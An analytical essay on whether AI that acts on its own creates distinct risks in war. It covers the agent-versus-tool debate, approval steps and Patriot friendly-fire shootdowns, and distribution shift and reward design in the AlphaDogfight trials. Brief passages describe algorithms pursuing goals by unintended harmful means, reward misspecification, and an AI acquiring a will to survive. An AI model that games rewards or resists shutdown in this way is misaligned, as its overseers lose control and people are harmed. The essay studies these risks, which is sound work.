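# Do AI systems that act on their own create distinct risks in war and conflict?

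## What it means to call an AI system a tool or an agent

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs. Some programs sort intelligence or suggest targets, and an officer then decides what to do. Others sit inside weapons that, once someone has switched them on, can find and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. They still disagree about how to regulate them and whether new rules should be legally binding, as the Turkish news site Anews reported after a review conference in Geneva in late 2026. Writers also disagree, more basically, about whether a machine that can act on its own is a new sort of danger or a weapon like any other, whose risks come from the people who build and use it.

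The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, that AI poses a new danger because it can process information and so replace humans in making decisions. "Knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill," he writes, because they lack the intelligence to make independent decisions. He concludes that "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent." In another version of the passage, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, Harari says that autonomous drones, unlike nuclear bombs, can choose their victims. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he says that whoever invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, whereas an AI starts to make that decision itself. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to the transcript in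 Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

In September 2023, he told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", and that a human had decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). He has since changed his mind about the word "tool", but he still says much the same thing about decisions, and that claim is the one worth examining.

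Harari also says that an AI "learns and changes by itself", and he makes unpredictability part of the definition, so that a system is not AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. He adds that AI systems find methods that nobody told them to use. His main example is social media. Companies gave their feed-ranking algorithms the task of keeping people on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter for longer. On Harari's account, the algorithms found that hate, fear and greed hold attention, and they spread material that stirred those feelings, although nobody had told them to and the people in charge did not intend it.

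The example is useful because it separates a goal that people set (more engagement) from a means that they did not choose (outrage). But it is weaker evidence than he suggests. He gives no measurements in the interview, and a sceptic could reply that the episode shows careless management, since the companies chose the number to maximise and were free to look at what the software was promoting.

Harari calls a robot uprising unlikely and a distraction from two other scenarios. AI could inflame existing conflicts between human powers, with an arms race in which a small spark sets off a very large war, or people could lose control to systems they no longer understand. In the Noema interview, he expects the trouble in war to come from "AI bureaucrats", with people still pressing the trigger. His argument therefore covers software that never fires a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short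 essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he adds that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everyone could picture, while AI creates hundreds, many of them hard to imagine. Even if he is right, a long list of threats does not show which of them come from the machine acting on its own.

### The case that AI is still a tool

Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, answers Harari directly in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She distinguishes between framing AI as a competitor to humans, as a collaborator with them, and as a tool they use. She says Harari treats AI as a competitor, and she defends the view that it is a tool. Her main reason is that an agent, by definition, acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct, and reflects on itself, which she says machines cannot currently do. She rejects the idea of human–machine collaboration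 on similar grounds, because collaborators need comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility.

She also has a practical reason, which is the better of the two. She argues that the way people talk about AI affects how they design, regulate and use it. Calling the machine the agent takes agency away from individuals and gives it to the machine or, more accurately, to those who design and control it, a point she takes from the philosopher Thomas Fuchs. In a military setting, saying "the system chose the target" could help the people who bought the system, set its thresholds and deployed it avoid blame.

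The definition of agency matters less to the risks of AI in war than it appears to. Margaryan lists the marks of agency and states that machines lack them, but she does not argue the point at length. A program that writes out a ten-step plan and then follows it has something that functions like forethought. Whether this is real forethought depends on whether forethought must be a state of mind, but the answer does not change the danger to soldiers and civilians near the program's targets. A machine with none of her marks of agency can still kill the wrong person without human approval. Even tools can do harm in her view, since people can come to depend on them, and on the logic built into them, in ways that diminish human autonomy.

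A stronger form of the sceptical case needs no theory of agency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, though they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They argue that the remedies for accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (a system pursuing something other than what its makers intended) look very different depending on whether one thinks of AI as ordinary technology or as something humanlike. In a later guide to the essay, they explain that "normal" was a protest against treating AI as exceptional, and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology".

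The prediction rests mostly on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Institutions change slowly, managers avoid risk, regulators get in the way, and fitting a new system into established work costs money. These delays give people time to find and correct problems. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not continuous with earlier ones. That seems logically right, since slow adoption is evidence about institutions and doesn't settle what the technology can do. Narayanan and Kapoor have also faced the objection that AI's emergent capabilities, which appear without anyone having designed them, make it fundamentally different from earlier technologies. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary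 Government Intervention* responds largely with policy arguments, describing the drawbacks of extraordinary state intervention and arguing for resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks.

For war there is a more serious difficulty, and Narayanan and Kapoor raised it themselves. They treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Scott Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, takes up the exception. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that the brakes on civilian adoption are weak in armed forces, or even work in reverse:

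- Rivalry rewards whoever adopts early. The Pentagon's AI strategy describes a race in which "speed wins", and it puts units whose exercises fail to make meaningful use of AI at risk of losing resources.
- Other people bear the cost of mistakes. Taxpayers pay for the failed projects, and civilians on the battlefield pay for the errors.
- Secrecy hides performance. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but hardly anyone outside the armed forces can check a classified targeting system.

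So the best version of the sceptical case is not meant to cover the battlefield. That does not make Harari right, because Sullivan's three reasons would apply to any promising weapon that governments develop in a hurry and in secret, whether or not it is an agent. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that most impressive uses of AI so far come from commerce, and that the conditions that make them viable there may not hold in war. For example, AI depends on data, and war is full of fog and friction. This argument is compatible with Sullivan's, and together they suggest that armed forces may be rushing to adopt AI systems in the setting where those systems work worst.

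### Acting without a mind

Harari and Margaryan largely talk past each other because they use "decide" in different senses. In a thin sense, a device decides when its response to an input determines which of several things happens. In a thick sense, deciding means weighing reasons and forming an intention, as a person does. Margaryan denies that machines decide in the thick sense, but Harari's argument about weapons requires only the thin one. At Davos, according to Digital Watch's transcript, Harari said that there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, and that they are obviously not persons because they have neither body nor mind. He also said that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", which fits poorly with those remarks, but his argument does not depend on it.

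A landmine illustrates the thin sense. Someone buries and arms it, and when enough weight later presses on its plate, the fuse fires and the charge explodes. Nobody approves the explosion when it happens, and the person who laid the mine may be far away or dead. The mine has no awareness or desires, and any purpose it serves came from the person who laid it. But who it kills, and when, depends on what presses on the plate.

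A system can act without approval if it has a sensor, a condition, and a mechanism that goes off when the condition is met. It doesn't need consciousness or aims of its own. Harari's claim that bombs don't decide whom to kill is therefore not true of all bombs, because some have long done so in the only sense his argument needs.

A mine also acts on its own, but it applies one crude test, which the soldier who lays it understands completely. An AI system may apply a test that no person wrote or can state, or it may work out a course of action that nobody considered. This is a real difference between a mine and a trained system, but the case for treating AI as distinct then rests on where the rule came from and how much the system works out for itself, rather than on its acting alone.

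### Autonomy, learning and initiative

Three properties are tangled together in the word "agent", and it helps to give each a name.

**Autonomy** means carrying out a task, such as an attack, without a human approving each act. A machine can be autonomous in one task but not in another. For example, a missile can steer itself but have no part in selecting its target.

**Learning** means acquiring behaviour from training data or experience rather than from rules that a person wrote. A system can stop learning before it is deployed, or it can keep changing in use. Harari's phrase "learns and changes by itself" does not distinguish between these two cases.

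**Initiative** means that a system chooses its own intermediate goals, how to pursue them, and when to act or ask a human. A person may still set the final goal. The feed algorithms in Harari's story, if he tells it correctly, showed a little initiative.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It works from sensor data and target characteristics that people defined beforehand, so, as Anews notes, its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it includes some weapons that contain no AI and excludes a drone whose remote pilot makes every decision about targets and force. A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a human. An AI agent is a system that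 plans, uses software tools and acts over many steps toward a goal. Today's agents are usually built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it.

The table compares typical designs of five systems, though particular models differ. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries explosives and circles over an area until it finds a target.

| System | Autonomy | Learning | Initiative |
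|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes. It explodes with nobody approving | No. A fixed mechanism responds to weight or contact | No |
| Homing missile | In part. A person picks the target and fires; the missile steers itself from there | Usually no. Engineers wrote the guidance rules | No |
| Loitering munition | Varies. Some models wait for an operator to confirm the target; others attack on a match | Varies. Some match a fixed signal, such as a radar's; others use trained image recognition | Little or none. It searches where, and for what, people told it to |
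| Target-recommending software | No, provided that a person really decides on each strike | Usually yes. It finds patterns in large bodies of data | Little or none. It returns the kind of answer it exists to return |
| Language-model agent | Depends on the permissions people give it | Yes | Yes. It picks its own steps and software tools on the way to a goal |

The crudest device here is the only one that is clearly autonomous, and it neither learns nor plans. Software that recommends targets learns but has no autonomy. A language-model agent that must ask permission before every act has initiative and learning, but no autonomy. Because a system can have one of these properties without the others, evidence about one is not evidence about the rest, and a single verdict on "AI that acts on its own" will usually apply only to the property the speaker had in mind.

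Autonomy, learning and initiative each need their own comparison. To see what autonomy adds, one would compare a weapon that waits for approval with the same weapon without the approval step. For learning, one would compare a trained system with a hand-written one doing the same job under the same supervision. For initiative, one would look for steps that nobody requested and ask whether they did harm. Real cases seldom separate the properties this cleanly. The properties can also matter more in combination. If a trained recogniser mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, an analyst who checks the match loses a few minutes, but a munition that fires on the match without a check kills the passengers.

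The entry for target-recommending software carries a condition that may not hold in practice. In the Noema interview, Harari relays two accounts of Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In one, the army largely bombs what the software selects, with very little human checking. In the other, analysts review the evidence thoroughly before anyone strikes. He says he is not sure which to believe and suspects that practice varied over the war. The software could be the same in both accounts, but human approval is real in only one, so nobody can determine the degree of autonomy from the product's specification.

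### Three senses of "distinct risk"

People who say that AI creates a distinct risk in war may mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

They may mean a new kind of failure, one that earlier weapons could not produce. The natural candidate is a system that reaches its assigned goal by a harmful route that nobody ordered. No landmine or missile does this. But soldiers do. They exceed their orders, misread them, and find shortcuts their commanders would have forbidden. A failure can be new for a weapon and very old for an army, and a claim of novelty should say which comparison it has in mind. (Whether the law should treat such a system more like a weapon or more like a soldier is a further matter.)

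People who call a risk from AI distinct may mean that a familiar failure has become larger or more likely. Misidentifying targets is one such failure, and it does not require AI. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to it. He also reports that Lavender and Habsora, two Israeli programs that recommend targets, helped raise the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. He then supposes that every one of those targets was lawful. The law of war requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, but not to add up the harm across strikes. More lawful targets therefore mean more strikes in which some civilian deaths are permissible, and the total can climb steeply without any breach of the rule. Sullivan notes that the programs' accuracy is unknown and hotly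 disputed, but this argument does not depend on it. The argument does not depend on autonomy either, since the programs only recommend targets, so a risk can be distinct in this sense without any machine acting alone.

Or they may mean a change in who can answer for the harm. The worry is that there will be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. If an operator cannot know what a weapon will strike, blaming the operator for that strike may be unfair, and the programmer and the commander can each point to someone else. Margaryan's warning is relevant because calling the machine an agent may help create this gap, while seeming only to describe it. But a soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it either, and people do not usually conclude that nobody is answerable for mines, so not knowing the particular victim cannot be enough to create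 a gap. Accountability can also fail because of secrecy. Classification rules and the state secrets privilege, which Sullivan describes, can keep outsiders from learning what a system did. In those cases a responsible person may well exist, but the public never finds out who it is.

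## Attacks without a human approving each one

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) comes close to isolating the effect of autonomy by comparing a weapon that waits for human approval with the same weapon without the approval step. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, leaves legal and moral questions aside and assumes that the weapon performs lawfully under most conditions. He focuses on how much harm it could do when it fails.

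Scharre thinks a buyer comparing two weapons should consider their damage potential as well as how often they fail. By damage potential, he means the harm a faulty weapon can do before a human operator can correct it. This grows with the size of the warhead, the speed of attack, the ammunition on board, the range, and the time it takes someone to intervene after the fault begins.

An approval step shortens that time. A weapon that needs approval stops after each task and waits. A supervised weapon carries on unless somebody stops it, so supervision helps only if the supervisor can see that something is wrong and react fast enough. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car in dense highway traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver only the illusion of control. Nobody can step in while a fully autonomous weapon is carrying out its task.

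He works this through with four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two of them exist, and two are hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Who settles on the target | Time in the air | Wrong attacks possible before a human can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One per launch, and operators can stop launching |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The munition, within an area that a person chose | Over two and a half hours | One per munition, but operators may be unable to recall those already flying |
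| Drone that asks permission | The drone finds it and a person approves | Long enough to search a wide area | One, after which the person can refuse the rest |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Suppose all four carry the same sensor and recognition software, and the software mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones. The HARM can hit a friendly radar only if one lies in its path during its short flight. The Harpy has hours to find one. The drone that attacks without human approval can find several, and it will keep attacking until it runs out of missiles.

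The operator's decision also differs. Someone who fires a HARM has a particular radar in mind and can consider whether it stands next to houses, whereas a Harpy's operator can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in that area is acceptable.

The HARM and the Harpy also differ in how long and how widely they search, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human approval. The two drones make a much better comparison, but nobody has a record of how they perform. Scharre's argument is therefore mostly reasoning about how such weapons must behave. It is still a good argument, because it assumes little more than that a person who must approve the next attack has a chance to refuse it.

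Scharre adds that copies of a weapon share their software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and an enemy who finds it can exploit it everywhere. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side at once. A low error rate in testing is limited reassurance, because a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces could still hit hundreds of them if it encounters them millions of times in a campaign.

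### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how much an approval step could be worth. The numbers are invented and describe no real weapon.

Suppose a fault makes a weapon attack only friendly or civilian targets. If nobody reviews the attacks, the weapon carries out 20 before outsiders notice and shut it down. Now suppose a reviewer sees each proposed attack beforehand and has probability *c* of catching the error. The first time the reviewer catches it, the system is shut down permanently.

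The first wrongful attack goes ahead only if the reviewer misses the first error, which has probability 1 − *c*. The second goes ahead only if the reviewer misses twice in a row, which has probability (1 − *c*)². The *k*-th attack therefore happens with probability (1 − *c*)^*k*, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is the sum of these probabilities:

E = (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … + (1 − *c*)²⁰

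With no reviewer, *c* is 0, every term equals 1, and the total is 20. With *c* = 0.8, the total is 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on, or 0.25. The right-hand column below shows what happens if a catch blocks only that attack and the weapon carries on to the next.

| Chance of catching each error | Wrongful attacks if the first catch halts the system | Wrongful attacks if a catch blocks only one attack |
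|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |

Most of the benefit comes from shutting the weapon down after the first bad attack is caught. A reviewer with *c* = 0.8 who only blocks bad attacks reduces the total from 20 to 4, a factor of 5. Shutting the weapon down after the first catch reduces it to 0.25, a further factor of 16. Even a reviewer who catches one error in ten cuts the damage by more than half if the first catch leads to a shutdown.

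The same figures show why failure rates alone can mislead. An unreviewed weapon does 80 times as much damage per fault as one with the good reviewer, so it would have to develop such faults one-eightieth as often for them to do the same total damage.

But the formula depends on generous assumptions: that the reviewer has enough time and information to judge each attack, that a halt takes effect at once, and that review has no drawbacks when the weapon is working properly. The most important assumption is that each check is independent of the last. If instead 80% of reviewers catch every error and 20% approve everything, the chance of catching the first error is still 0.8, but the expected number of wrongful attacks is 4 (a fifth of 20), because a reviewer who misses the first error will also miss the other nineteen. Reviewers who approve by habit are a familiar problem with software that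 only advises, and here they would remove most of the protection.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) gives an insider's account. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, he led the Army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators.

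In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Lower skies are more crowded and confusing, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage every step, and after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

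None of this involved learning from data or initiative. Engineers wrote the rules, which makes Patriot a useful case for looking at autonomy separately.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, lost on 24 March according to Scharre, or 23 March according to other accounts. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A separate electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. According to Scharre, the battery was in the mode that requires approval, so the operator could have refused to fire. The operator accepted the classification and authorised the shot, which killed both of the Tornado's crew. As Hawley points out, the rules permitted a battery to defend itself against an anti-radiation missile, so the Patriot crew followed its instructions on the basis of a false identification.

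Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone. By then, commanders had decided they wanted a second check before any launch, and they ordered units to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending them only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Hawley says that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

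The interceptor flew towards the place where the missile should have been and switched on its own seeker. It hit a US Navy F-18 instead and killed the pilot. The crew could in principle have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and he doubts that the crew knew what they had hit.

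Larry Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, gives a different account of the F-18 shootdown. He says that Patriot misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile and recommended it as a target, and that an operator approved the engagement despite information to the contrary. Hawley's account is more detailed, and Scharre's largely agrees with it, although Scharre says that investigators could not establish why the interceptor headed for the F-18. Both shootdowns were failures of human approval if Lewis is right, whereas on Hawley's account a person gave an order that unintentionally amounted to permission to fire.

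The Tornado shootdown shows the danger of bad human review rather than of having no review. The F-18 shootdown is a better example of an attack without approval, though even there the fatal step was a human order. Scharre says that humans were in the loop both times and that, although they failed to prevent either shootdown, they regained control quickly and prevented many more. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot might well have repeated the Tornado error, given how often batteries had "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

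This is plausible, but the record only partly supports it. Those who stepped in were mostly commanders responding to a death rather than reviewers who had caught an error. Their first remedy left the automatic mode on and did not prevent the second shootdown. By Scharre's count, Patriot fired in only 11 engagements during the invasion, so a fault had few chances to recur.

Patriot's failure rate depends on what the failures are counted against. Two of those 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which Army investigators called unacceptable. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, Patriot had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and the failure rate per opportunity was tiny.

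The aftermath shows that requiring human approval can also put soldiers at risk. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The formula above counts only the wrongful attacks that a reviewer prevents, so it would have left out any soldiers killed by a Scud while a battery waited for permission.

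### An older cause: how armies buy software

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks for the cause of such accidents much earlier, in how armed forces acquire software. Two older theories dominate this subject. Normal accident theory, which Scharre uses, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little slack between one failure and the next. The theory of high reliability organisations holds instead that a careful, experienced organisation can run dangerous technology safely. Ding objects that both theories cover a system only once it is in use.

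Ding points to the "waterfall" method of development, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end. By then serious changes are slow and expensive. Known faults stay in, displays confuse their users, and developers never learn how crews will actually use the equipment. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

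Patriot is a good example of this. Exercises before the war had shown that it had trouble telling friend from foe, and a Defense Science Board task force said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected this nor included it in training. Ding traces these failures to a development process that goes back at least to 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software. He doubts that better operators could have helped much in the Tornado case, since the operators had about a minute to decide and little information to justify overruling the machine.

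He gives an even plainer example from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The battery failed because a timing error in its software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

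Ding's explanation fits the F-18 case less well. He accepts that false tracks from radars working close together were hard to foresee, and that normal accident theory suits this accident better. His choice of cases is also a problem, because the waterfall method was the usual way of developing American military software and so must also have been used for many systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. The method is therefore better at explaining why faults survive than why a particular system has an accident. His one contrasting case is flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with users and repaired an outage within 12 hours. As he says, that was a single mission, and the software did not fire weapons.

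Ding and Scharre are mostly answering different questions, which makes their views easier to reconcile. Ding explains where faults come from, and autonomy seems to add little there, since badly designed software can kill people even when a human is in full control. His best example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would, and the display had no indicator for changes in altitude to correct them. Scharre is concerned with what happens once a fault exists. Better procurement would reduce faults, but those that remained would still do more damage in a weapon that nobody could stop.

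### How large is the risk in practice?

Lewis examined the most common fears about military AI: that it would destroy humanity, that it was unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for it, and that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. He concluded that, in practice, these concerns posed a low risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire. Some depended on machines having general, human-like intelligence, which he considered a distant prospect. Others did not account for the fact that armed forces use weapons within a larger process of planning, rules and supervision.

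Lewis also describes "serious and immediate risks" in the same paper, including attacks on the wrong target, although readers sometimes take his reassurance as a finding that autonomy is safe. He worries that autonomous weapons may have no operator to override a mistake, and that a weapon out of contact loses the steady exchange of messages that units normally use to correct misunderstandings. Scharre makes a similar argument. Lewis's reassurance also depended on the technology of 2018, when he could describe the systems as narrow tools for specific tasks, so it should be reexamined before it is applied to newer systems.

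His more lasting claim is that humans can exercise control earlier than the last moment. He describes how international forces in Afghanistan reduced the civilian casualties they caused. Commanders prioritized protecting civilians, planners looked for alternatives to heavy weapons, and intelligence staff spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Something similar could work for an autonomous weapon, which commanders might restrict to a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. But the Afghan evidence concerns human soldiers, so it supports the general approach without showing that it works for machines.

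Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, take nearly the opposite view. They catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated features and closely examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had moved from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, a role that was small but impossibly demanding. They argue that control at the point of use is decisive and that earlier control, such as during research and development, cannot replace it. An operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output.

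These conditions may explain why *c* is high or low in the formula. The Tornado's fate suggests that a nominal reviewer may contribute very little. But it doesn't show that earlier control is useless, and Bode and Watts's close studies are all of failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often supervision works. A sensible reading is that limits on where and when a weapon operates reduce the harm from a fault that nobody catches, and a capable reviewer reduces the number of times a fault repeats.

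An armed force can sometimes automate much of a weapon's work and still have a person approve each attack. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, automatically tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits. According to Scharre, a person then confirms each target before the gun fires. The person adds a check without having to aim, but this still requires a few seconds to spare.

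### When a drone loses its operator

An enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its distant human operator, so designers must decide in advance what the weapon will do if the link fails. Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone does the same but may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack targets that nobody has approved.

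Many discussions of current drones concern a more limited capability, known in the military literature as last-mile targeting. An operator finds a target and steers the drone towards it, and onboard software completes the attack if the link drops on the final approach. This is close to Scharre's fail-safe option, since a person chose the target. The drone resembles a homing missile more than a Harpy, and a faulty one can hit only one wrong target.

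This difference can easily disappear, however. If the target drives behind a building and the software picks up a similar vehicle on the other side, the drone has in effect chosen a new target. The interceptor that killed the F-18 pilot did much the same when it found an aircraft where a missile was expected. It therefore matters more whether a drone keeps looking after losing its target than whether its maker calls it autonomous.

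It is much harder to say to what extent drones in Ukraine and other current wars now finish attacks in this way. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, list last-mile targeting as a potential role of AI in weapons, separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They caution that much about military systems is classified or only partly public, so some discussion of them requires educated guesswork. They add that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces, without examining it.

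The same caution applies to drones. A manufacturer may claim that its drone can complete an attack without a link to its operator, and a delivery to the front shows that a unit has the drone, but neither shows that anyone has used the feature. Documenting an autonomous finish would require evidence that the link failed, that the software completed the attack, and that the drone hit the target the operator had chosen. A headline figure for Ukraine that lacks this evidence should not be treated as a count of autonomous attacks. Assessing how safe the practice is would also require data on failures, which manufacturers and armies have little reason to publish.

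Jamming gives armed forces a reason to move from the fail-safe option to the fail-deadly one, because a drone that can attack only approved targets is of little use against targets that appear after it loses its link. In 2016, Scharre was not convinced that they needed to go that far. Jam-resistant radios can still carry small amounts of data over short distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft or vehicle could approve targets for drones flying ahead. He also thought it was not worth cutting the link deliberately to keep hackers out, because malicious software can still enter during maintenance, and without a link nobody could then call the drone back.

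## Behaviour learned from data

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot followed in 2003, so investigators could look for the ones that led it to classify a Tornado as a missile. With a trained system, they would have much less to read, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusted automatically during training.

Engineers can train a system with examples. To build a vehicle recogniser, they collect thousands of pictures, which people label "tank", "bus" and so on. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations that use the weights, produces a guess for each picture. The computer measures how far the guess is from the label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough corrections, the network usually labels new pictures of the same kind correctly. Engineers do not write a description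 of a tank for the network, and the test it learns to apply is hard to state.

The other way is with rewards, and engineers call it reinforcement learning. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the loop. A program takes an action in a simulator, which returns the new situation and a reward, positive or negative. Over many rounds, the computer adjusts the program to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. If π stands for a policy and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the rewards at each step, training searches for

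π* = the π that maximises E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T]

where E means the average over many simulated runs of *T* steps. People write the *r*'s, and the computer finds π*. The designers can therefore check the reward line by line and still not know what the policy will do in a situation they haven't tried.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Training reduces a system's errors on the data engineers supply, and a test on similar data shows only how the system performs on data of that kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use.

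Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the resulting weakness brittleness, meaning that performance drops quickly outside the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant. They add that more testing in one place can make a weapon less reliable elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but field-test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it after a test, it fits Europe a little better, and it may get worse in the tropics even though the training data included them. The researchers say that such risks are already visible in deployed systems, but this example is hypothetical, as is their example of a forest-trained model that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

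A shift in how often objects appear can do damage even when each object looks as it did in training. The Army sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days brought only nine ballistic missile attacks, and a Pentagon task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy traffic at 4,000 to 1.

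The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles affects what share of a recogniser's alarms are correct, even when the software is the same. For example, a hypothetical recogniser might catch 99% of missiles and wrongly flag one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If testers show it equal numbers of each, 99.9% of its alarms are correct. With 4,000 aircraft to each missile, it raises about four false alarms for every real one, so only about 20% of its alarms are correct.

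Distribution shift can also cause failures in systems with hand-written rules, such as Patriot, but these failures are harder to foresee in systems that learn from data. A programmer who wrote a rule about speed and angle of descent can list the conditions in which it will fail, but nobody can do this for a trained recogniser without knowing which features of the image it relies on.

### What the AlphaDogfight programs were rewarded for

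Designers can also misspecify the reward, so that a policy earns a high reward by doing something they did not want. The AlphaDogfight Trials are a useful case because several participants published what they rewarded.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gunfights. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the scoring rule. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet the damage per second was

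(3000 − *d*) / 2500

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The score favoured getting close.

A program still learning to fly almost never points its aircraft's nose at the target, so it almost never scores. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warn that shaping often encourages behaviour unintended by the designers or against the spirit of the game.

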